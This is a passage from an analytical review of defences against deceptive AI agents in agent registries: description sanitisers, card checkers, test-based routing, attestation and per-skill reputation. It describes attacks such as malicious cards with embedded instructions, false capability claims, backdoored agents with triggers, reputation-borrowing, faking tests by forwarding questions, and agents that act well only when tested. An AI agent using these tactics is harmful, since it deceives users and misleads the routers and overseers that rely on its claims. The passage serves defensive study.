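With no attack, DescGuard lowered the success rate from 84.31% to 82.35%, which is probably a difference of one task out of 51 and could be chance. The test was also easy, because DescGuard processed only the database worker's description, while the benchmark's tasks mostly involve web pages, documents, images and video. Losing some detail about a database worker would probably matter little for those tasks. Nobody has measured what happens when DescGuard rewrites every description in a registry, including those of the specialists that the queries need.

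*Standing, Not Truth* suggests that a defence's side effects depend heavily on how much text it removes. Deleting the entire free-text description changed 12.7% of one model's choices between honest software packages and 21.0% of another's. Deleting only the sentence that made a claim about a competitor changed 0.9% and 2.6%. DescGuard falls between those extremes. A few publishers lost much more text than average, keeping only 28% to 42% of it when the tool found something to delete.

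A less drastic option is to leave the text in place and warn the model about it. The same study tested this on false claims about rivals. With a general warning that descriptions are unverified, 51 of 72 attacks still succeeded. Putting a label around the suspect sentence reduced that to 3, and in those cases the agent mistook the label for an official warning about the honest package. Deleting the sentence stopped all 72 attacks.

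A provider could also write text aimed at DescGuard's own language models. Yu and colleagues therefore call the tool a best-effort mitigation and suggest placing a detector in front of it. SecCard could be that detector, rejecting obviously manipulative descriptions before DescGuard cleans the rest.

### False claims that look honest

The main objection to both defences is that a false skill description can read just like an honest one. For example, an honest medical agent's card might say that it checks two drugs for interactions, takes a list of medicines and doses, and returns a severity rating. An agent with no drug database can make the same modest claims. They fit DescGuard's categories and contain nothing for SecCard's rules or judge to flag. Neither defence observes the agent's behaviour, which is what makes the claims false.

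Better judges can't fix this. If two cards have the same wording, a checker that sees only the wording must treat them alike, apart from random variation. Its recall on lies that look exactly like honest cards therefore equals its false-alarm rate. If a share m of deceptive cards contains visible signs of manipulation, overall recall is

recall = m · r + (1 − m) · f

If 60 of 100 deceptive cards show visible signs, a judge with the best figures above catches about 58 of those 60 and probably one of the other 40, so its recall is 59% instead of 97%. The real share of deceptive cards with visible signs, m, is unknown and would probably fall once providers knew that registries were checking.

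Yu and colleagues acknowledge that false claims about what an agent does "may survive" DescGuard, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues say that SecCard doesn't verify behaviour. *Standing, Not Truth* reviewed twelve published defences, mostly against prompt injection, and found that none could separate a false claim about a competitor from ordinary marketing. Its own standing rule would also admit the false drug-interaction claim, because the publisher makes that claim about its own agent.

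The checks are still worthwhile because they block some of the attacker's most effective tactics. GPT-5.5 caught every embedded instruction in both of SecCard's test sets. In the selection experiments, both embedded instructions and plain boasts strongly swayed models' choices. DescGuard would probably delete the boasts, but nobody has tested it on the descriptions from those experiments.

Without instructions and praise, an attacker has to rely on a plausible claim about skills. This might still be enough, since some models strongly favour the first candidate on a list. If the shortlist is sorted by relevance score, a deceptive agent that ranks first would have that advantage.

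### Would the ranking change?

SecCard's tests measured whether a judge flagged a card, and DescGuard's tests used a planner that reads every description. Neither paper tested its defence on an embedding ranking.

SecCard can affect the ranking only by excluding a card, because a card that passes reaches the ranker unchanged and keeps its relevance score. DescGuard changes the text, which would change the score and might raise it. Under BM25, a word such as "unrivalled" rarely matches a user's question, so it usually just adds length, which lowers the score. With the usual constants, cutting a description from 20% above average length to the average raises the weight of a word that occurs once from 0.92 to 1.00. Removing irrelevant praise could also move an embedding closer to users' questions.

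The ranking results of He and colleagues suggest that cleaning descriptions would leave most of the attack intact. Under every ranker, exaggeration alone ranked first far less often than the full method, which describes the skill in terms close to what users ask. DescGuard preserves descriptions of what an agent does, so it would probably leave that wording in place.

Cleaning also keeps the honest specialist's details about inputs, outputs and limits, which can lower the specialist's score and which an attacker can leave out. A registry could reduce this disadvantage by ranking agents only on the part of the cleaned text that describes what they do, and showing the rest to the language model that makes the final choice. However, a false claim about the skill would still count as much as a true one.

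Someone could run all 528 descriptions from He and colleagues' test through DescGuard, rank them again with the same five rankers, and count how often the malicious agent still comes first. The pool would also need some real medical and legal specialists to show whether cleaning the descriptions helps them get their queries back.

In *Linguistic Firewall*, Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of deceptive descriptions by using a router that reads no descriptions and chooses agents by how well they did on test questions.

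## Testing agents instead of trusting what they say

Alsheich and colleagues call their router ANTAP, short for Automatic Non-Textual Agent Picker. When an agent registers, the operator runs it on a set of trusted test questions, and the router uses the results to predict which agent will do best on each new question.

### From test results to a route

The main experiments used 1,000 MMLU questions as the test set. The questions' embeddings form the rows of a matrix Q. Every agent answers every question. ANTAP records +1 if the answer is right and the agent made no unauthorised tool calls, and −1 otherwise. These marks form a matrix Y with one row per agent, and ANTAP computes

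W = Y (QQᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Q

This is ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear map, here from a question's embedding to each agent's mark. I is the identity matrix. The constant λ, which the researchers set to 1, stops the fit from following chance results too closely. W has one row per agent. For a new question with embedding z, the router computes the scores s = Wz and sends the question to the agent with the highest score.

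Suppose there are only two test questions, one about drugs with embedding (1, 0) and one about tax with embedding (0, 1). A user then asks whether the cost of a medicine is tax-deductible, and this question has embedding (0.8, 0.6).

| Agent | Drug question | Tax question | Row of W | Score on the new question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical agent | +1 | −1 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.1 |
| Tax agent | −1 | +1 | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.1 |
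| Malicious agent with neither skill | −1 | −1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.7 |

The malicious agent ranks last whatever is written on its card. The medical agent ranks first because the new question is slightly closer to the drug question. That may be the wrong choice, since ANTAP has data only on how agents did on similar questions.

Everything in the formula except Y depends only on the test questions, so the operator can compute it once. Adding an agent then takes one run of the test and one multiplication. ANTAP took about 27 milliseconds to route a query, compared with 428 for a router that read descriptions.

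### What the hijack rates measure

The experiments used four honest agents and one malicious agent, whose description contained an instruction to send it every query. They compared ANTAP with EmbedLLM, a learned router fitted to the same test questions, and with the AutoGen framework's standard router, in which a small Llama model reads every agent's description.

| Router | MMLU: queries sent to the malicious agent | MMLU: questions answered correctly | Big-Bench Hard: queries sent to the malicious agent |
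|---|---|---|---|
| ANTAP | 0.2% | 65.1% | 0.4% |
| EmbedLLM | 5.8% | 46.3% | 0.9% |
| AutoGen | 75.3% | 12.3% | 67.3% |

The malicious agent was a mock that always answered wrongly, so it scored −1 on every test question. Any router that learns from test results should avoid such an agent, so ANTAP's 0.2% result mostly confirms that the scoring works. A harder test would use an agent that answers most questions correctly and misuses the rest.

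The 75.3% for the text-reading router is also doubtful. In the paper's ablation table, which varies one setting at a time, the same router sent only 24.69% of queries to the malicious agent under the default settings. Picking at random among five agents would give 20%. The figures in that row are multiples of 1/239, so they probably come from 239 questions, too many for chance to explain a gap of 50 points, and the paper doesn't explain it. ANTAP did better in every comparison, sending 1.26% of queries to the malicious agent in the ablation table, but its advantage over a text-reading router could be about 23 points or about 75.

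The attack on that router was also an embedded instruction, which a text check would probably catch. Alsheich and colleagues didn't test plausible but false claims about skills. ANTAP would ignore such claims, but how often they would fool the other routers is unknown.

The evaluation also included five backdoored agents, each based on a Llama 2 model trained to misbehave when a trigger phrase appeared. ANTAP sent between 0.3% and 2.4% of the triggered queries to these agents, but the test questions had included the triggers in half of the cases, and a real operator wouldn't know the triggers.

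The researchers reran the tests with the triggered questions removed from the test set, and ANTAP's rate was still only 0.6% to 4.6%. But ANTAP avoided the backdoored agent because that agent was weak. It answered about 33% of ordinary questions correctly, while the best honest agent answered about 71%. Poor accuracy would not have ruled out a backdoored agent as good as the best honest one.

The 71% also raises doubts about whether the routing helps. ANTAP's accuracy in the backdoor tests was 68.2% in the main results and 70.5% at best when the researchers varied its settings. These figures and the 71% cover different mixes of questions, but they suggest that always using the best agent would have worked about as well. The honest agents in the main experiments were two small general models and two small models specialised in mathematics and coding, so those experiments provide little evidence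 about choosing between medical or legal specialists.

### When a test makes honesty pay

In the lemons model, any provider can copy a good provider's claim for nothing, so claims carry no information. Mittal's Theorem 2 adds a test that awards a credential. Passing costs a reliable provider c_H, and it costs an unreliable one c_H + c, because it has to fake the ability. The gain g is the extra income a provider gets when callers believe it is reliable. An equilibrium in which only reliable providers hold the credential exists if and only if

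c_H ≤ g and c > g − c_H

The proof checks whether each kind of provider would want to switch strategies. A reliable provider gains g from the credential and pays c_H for it, so it takes the test if c_H is no more than g. An unreliable provider would gain the same g but pay c_H + c to fake a pass, so it skips the test if c_H + c exceeds g.

In the earlier example, a provider earned $920 a month if callers knew it was reliable and $550 if they knew it wasn't, so g is $370. Suppose the test costs a reliable provider $50 a month. An unreliable provider won't take the test if passing would cost it more than $370 in total. The reliable provider can then spend $100 on better data and still keep $770, so investing in quality is profitable again. If the test cost $400, no reliable provider would take it.

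Faking can be much cheaper than this. MMLU's answers are public, so an agent could look them up. A malicious agent could also forward each test question to an honest specialist and return the specialist's answer. If the specialist charges five cents a question, passing a 1,000-question test costs $50 once, while the malicious agent gains $370 every month. The theorem is therefore a reason to use fresh questions and repeat the tests.

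The theorem also separates providers by ability, not by intent. An attacker who wants patients' data can run an excellent model, pass at the same cost as an honest provider and sell the patients' questions. In Mittal's terms, that attacker is a reliable provider. Data theft can also pay more than honest work, which raises g, so faking must cost more to deter an unskilled attacker.

### Medicine and finance are only partly testable

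A program can check the answers to some medical and financial questions. A registry could test an agent on known drug interactions using a reference database, or on loan repayments using arithmetic. The malicious agent in the ibuprofen example has no drug database, so it would probably fail the first test unless it bought or copied the answers.

Other questions have no answer key to test agents against. If a user's ankles have swollen since they started new tablets, the right advice depends on their history, and a clinician would have to judge the reply. Pension advice is also hard to grade because its results come so late. Mittal acknowledges that the lemons problem may have no protocol-level solution when nobody can build a credible test.

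A registry could still grade part of such advice, for example by checking whether the medical agent asked about kidney disease or the financial agent disclosed a commission. Experts would have to write those criteria, and an agent could learn to meet them and still give bad advice. An attacker could answer the checkable questions honestly, earn the credential and exploit the questions the registry can't check. A badge for "medicine" would mislead users unless it listed the tasks the agent had passed.

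### Third-party attestation and signed credentials

If every assistant tested every agent itself, much of the work would be redundant. Mittal proposes attestation, in which an independent party runs the test once and signs the result for all callers. The signed statement should name a public benchmark, record the random seed and include a transcript, so that anyone can repeat the test. A public log would expose fabricated results, and a tester could post a bond that it loses if a rerun shows it inflated a score.

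Mittal concedes that a provider and a tester can still profit from colluding until callers have seen enough bad results, and that a biased choice of questions won't be visible in a log. Repeatability also conflicts with secrecy, because attackers can study a benchmark that anyone can rerun. A tester could use new questions each time and publish them afterwards, but that takes more work.

Several designs from 2026 attach some kind of proof to an agent's listing. *TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) describes an identity system that makes an agent perform a trial task when it registers. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes signed credentials for each skill or tool an agent advertises. *Skillsets on the Chain* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents TrustAgentNet, which compares a submitted skill's measured performance with its claims. *A Scalable Trust Discovery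 Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a structure modeled on the internet's domain name system to certify agents' identities.

| Design | What a valid record proves | Tested against an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| TessIndex | The agent completed a trial task under conditions its provider selected | No |
| InterSAGE | A named issuer granted the skill or tool to this agent, and the grant is current and within the agent's permissions | No |
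| TrustAgentNet | For an AI model, measured accuracy matches claimed accuracy | Yes, with 10 dishonest models |
| Zhang and colleagues' design | Which registered identity the agent has, and which registry vouches for it | No, only speed and capacity |

**TessIndex** comes closest to testing a live agent's abilities. The provider selects conditions from a library and says what result it can achieve. The agent then does a dummy task inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can attest to what ran there. Verifiers check the record, and the system stores the proof on a blockchain.

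The proof is only as informative as the conditions. In the paper's sample listing, one condition checks whether the service's address works and another checks the payment method, and an agent with no medical knowledge could meet both. TessIndex also ranks candidates by how closely their listings match the user's request, so a deceptive description can still raise an agent's rank. Routers can filter by verification status, but Goenka and colleagues leave performance benchmarks and tests of fake capability claims to future work.

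**InterSAGE** would help in a narrower way. A drug database could issue a credential to each agent that has permission to use it, and an assistant could refuse to send interaction questions to an agent without one. Copying another agent's credential would fail because each credential names its holder. Permission to use a database doesn't show that the agent consults it or reads the result correctly, so Zou and colleagues go too far when they conclude that an agent can't advertise capabilities it doesn't possess. An attacker could also write a skill and sign for it as the issuer, since endorsement by the central registry is optional. The paper presents a design and leaves benchmarks and proofs for later.

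**TrustAgentNet** has the most direct evidence. Its verifying agent ran 50 image-classification models on their declared test data and compared the measured accuracy with the claimed accuracy. Gao and colleagues had built ten of the models to deceive, for example with invented accuracy figures, false dataset names or poisoned weights. The verifier caught all ten and passed the 40 honest ones.

Ten dishonest models is a small sample, though, since a verifier that missed a quarter of such models would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. Image classifiers are also easy to check because the test data comes with labels and the provider hands over the model. With a remote A2A agent, the assistant sees only the replies.

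Gao and colleagues also tried the verifier on 171 skills from ClawHub, where it compared the documentation with the code. It agreed with human annotators on 83.91% of 1,478 features. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.498 for features that described how a skill behaves, the ones that matter most for spotting hidden misconduct. The verifier read the skills without running them, and Gao and colleagues say it needs to run them to judge behaviour better.

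The design by Zhang and colleagues addresses a different problem, verifying an agent's identity. At its strictest setting, an assistant can confirm that an agent's domain, certificate and registry record all belong together. A malicious provider with a real domain could still pass every check. Discovery took 25 milliseconds on average, so identity checks need not slow a registry much, but the evaluation doesn't cover false claims about skills.

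### Earning trust on one skill and spending it on another

A router could also learn from agents' past work. A single score per agent would be a poor guide, since an agent that is good at weather may be bad at medicine. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) therefore scores each agent separately on each skill. In published results from 14 agents on tasks in seven kinds of app, choosing the best agent for each skill gave an average result of 0.784, compared with 0.743 for the best single agent. The gain was modest, partly because agents that did well on one skill tended to do well on the others.

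Most agents have little history on any given skill, so the formula borrows evidence from related skills:

score(i, k) = Σ W(k, j) · n(i, j) · o(i, j) / Σ W(k, j) · n(i, j)

Here i is the agent, k is the skill the query needs, and the sums run over all skills j. The agent has done n tasks, with an average result of o. The weight W is 1 for skill k and β, a small number such as 0.1, for a related skill.

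The attacker builds a perfect record on an easy skill and does nothing on the target skill. Only the easy skill is left in the formula, so the score is (β·n·o) / (β·n) = o, regardless of β or the number of tasks n. After one success on the easy skill, the attacker has a perfect score of 1 on the target skill, which it has never used.

An honest specialist can't easily match the newcomer's score. For example, a specialist that averages 0.8 over 24 tasks on the target skill and 0.9 over 24 tasks on the easy skill scores (19.2 + 2.16) / 26.4, or about 0.81, when β is 0.1. It loses to the newcomer, which has a single success on the easy skill.

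Xia and Wang simulated this attack on the published results, with note-taking as the easy skill and phone tasks as the target. They measured routing regret, the gap in true ability between the best available agent and the one the router chose, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack raised regret from 0 to 0.94, meaning the router replaced a very good agent with one that couldn't do the task. In a medical network, an attacker might answer simple questions about what common drugs are for, and then be sent questions about dangerous drug interactions.

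Attestation doesn't help because the agent has told no lie and its record on the easy skill is real. Capping the number of easy tasks that count doesn't work either, because one is enough. Xia and Wang also tried letting the data determine how much evidence about one skill should count toward another. This failed because the two skills were correlated among honest agents.

Their effective defence is a rule that an agent may not borrow any evidence for a skill until it has done at least one task that needs it. This cut the regret back to 0. An attacker can get past the rule by attempting one target task and failing it. It then needs 64 easy successes to win the queries, which give it a score of 6.4 / 7.4, or about 0.86. With two or more failures, it didn't win within 64 easy tasks. Doing 64 easy tasks may be little work for an automated agent, but without the rule the attack takes almost none.

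The formula has another weakness that these tests didn't cover. An agent that has tried one target task and succeeded also scores 1, so it beats a specialist with 95 successes in 100. A registry could correct this by adding two imaginary failures to every record. The newcomer would then score 1/3 and the specialist 95/102, or about 0.93.

The same problem could affect TrustAgentNet, which keeps one trust score per agent as a moving average over the skills it submits. A provider could raise that score with a few harmless skills before submitting a deceptive one. Each skill also has its own score, which limits the damage if routers use it. Gao and colleagues didn't test this attack.

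All these results assume that a program can check each outcome. Xia and Wang exclude work such as writing and summarising, where the only signal is a user's rating. Programs can't check much medical and financial advice either, and users often can't tell when it is wrong, so ratings would be an even weaker basis for reputation there than they are for writing.

### The agent that passes and then misbehaves

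An agent can behave well during testing and badly afterwards. It might recognise a benchmark question, notice that a request comes from the registry, or misbehave only when a user mentions a large account balance. A provider can also replace the underlying model after the test. Mittal would invalidate old evidence whenever the version changes, but in A2A the provider reports the version number, and a malicious provider could leave it unchanged.

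Hidden tests help with some of this. The assistant can mix questions with known answers into its normal traffic so the agent can't tell which ones are tests. If an agent misbehaves at random on 1% of queries, six hidden questions have about a 6% chance of catching it in a given month. If it misbehaves only with wealthy users, the questions can catch it only if they describe wealthy users.

A small chance of detection may be enough to deter a provider that hopes to stay in business. Mittal estimates the future income that an overclaiming provider loses when it is caught as roughly

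[δ / (1 − δ)] · p · g

where p is the chance of detection in each period and δ measures how much the provider values income in the next period compared with now. If δ is 0.95 a month, the first factor is 19, so the expected loss exceeds one month's gain when p is above about 5%. A weather agent would easily face that risk. For a pension adviser, p could be close to zero without hidden tests. The estimate also assumes that the provider can't simply register again under a new name, which Xia and Wang list as one of their attacks.

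Testing an agent's answers can't catch one that answers correctly but sells the user's query. ANTAP's scoring penalises unauthorised tool calls, but a registry can't detect those calls when the agent runs on its provider's servers. In this case, sending the agent less personal information protects the user better than testing it.

### New providers and the cost of testing

Testing is fairer to new honest providers than reputation is. With the two imaginary failures, a newcomer would need 28 successes in a row to overtake the specialist with 95 successes in 100, and a router that always picks the top agent would never send it a query. Under ANTAP, a newcomer can compete as soon as it has answered the test questions. The questions must cover its speciality, since a general medical test would reveal little about an agent that handles only rare childhood diseases.

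The cost of testing depends mainly on whether a program or a person marks the answers. If each answer costs one cent and a program marks it, a 1,000-question test costs $10 per agent. A registry with 10,000 agents would spend $100,000 per round, or $1.2 million a year for monthly tests. If a clinician has to spend two minutes reading each answer, marking one agent's test takes 33 hours. A small specialist with few queries might not earn enough to pay for that, which would break the first condition of Theorem 2.

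Shorter tests save money but make routing less accurate. When Alsheich and colleagues used a tenth of the test questions, ANTAP still avoided the backdoored agent, but its accuracy fell from 70.3% to 60.7%. This suggests that a short test can exclude an incompetent agent, but choosing well among competent ones takes a longer test.

A registry could therefore give every agent a short automatic test at registration and save the longer tests, including expert marking, for agents that receive many medical or financial queries. An agent that successfully diverted queries would receive enough of them to trigger the longer tests. An attacker could spread the queries over many agents to stay below the threshold, but each agent would have to pass the short test and rank high enough to be chosen.
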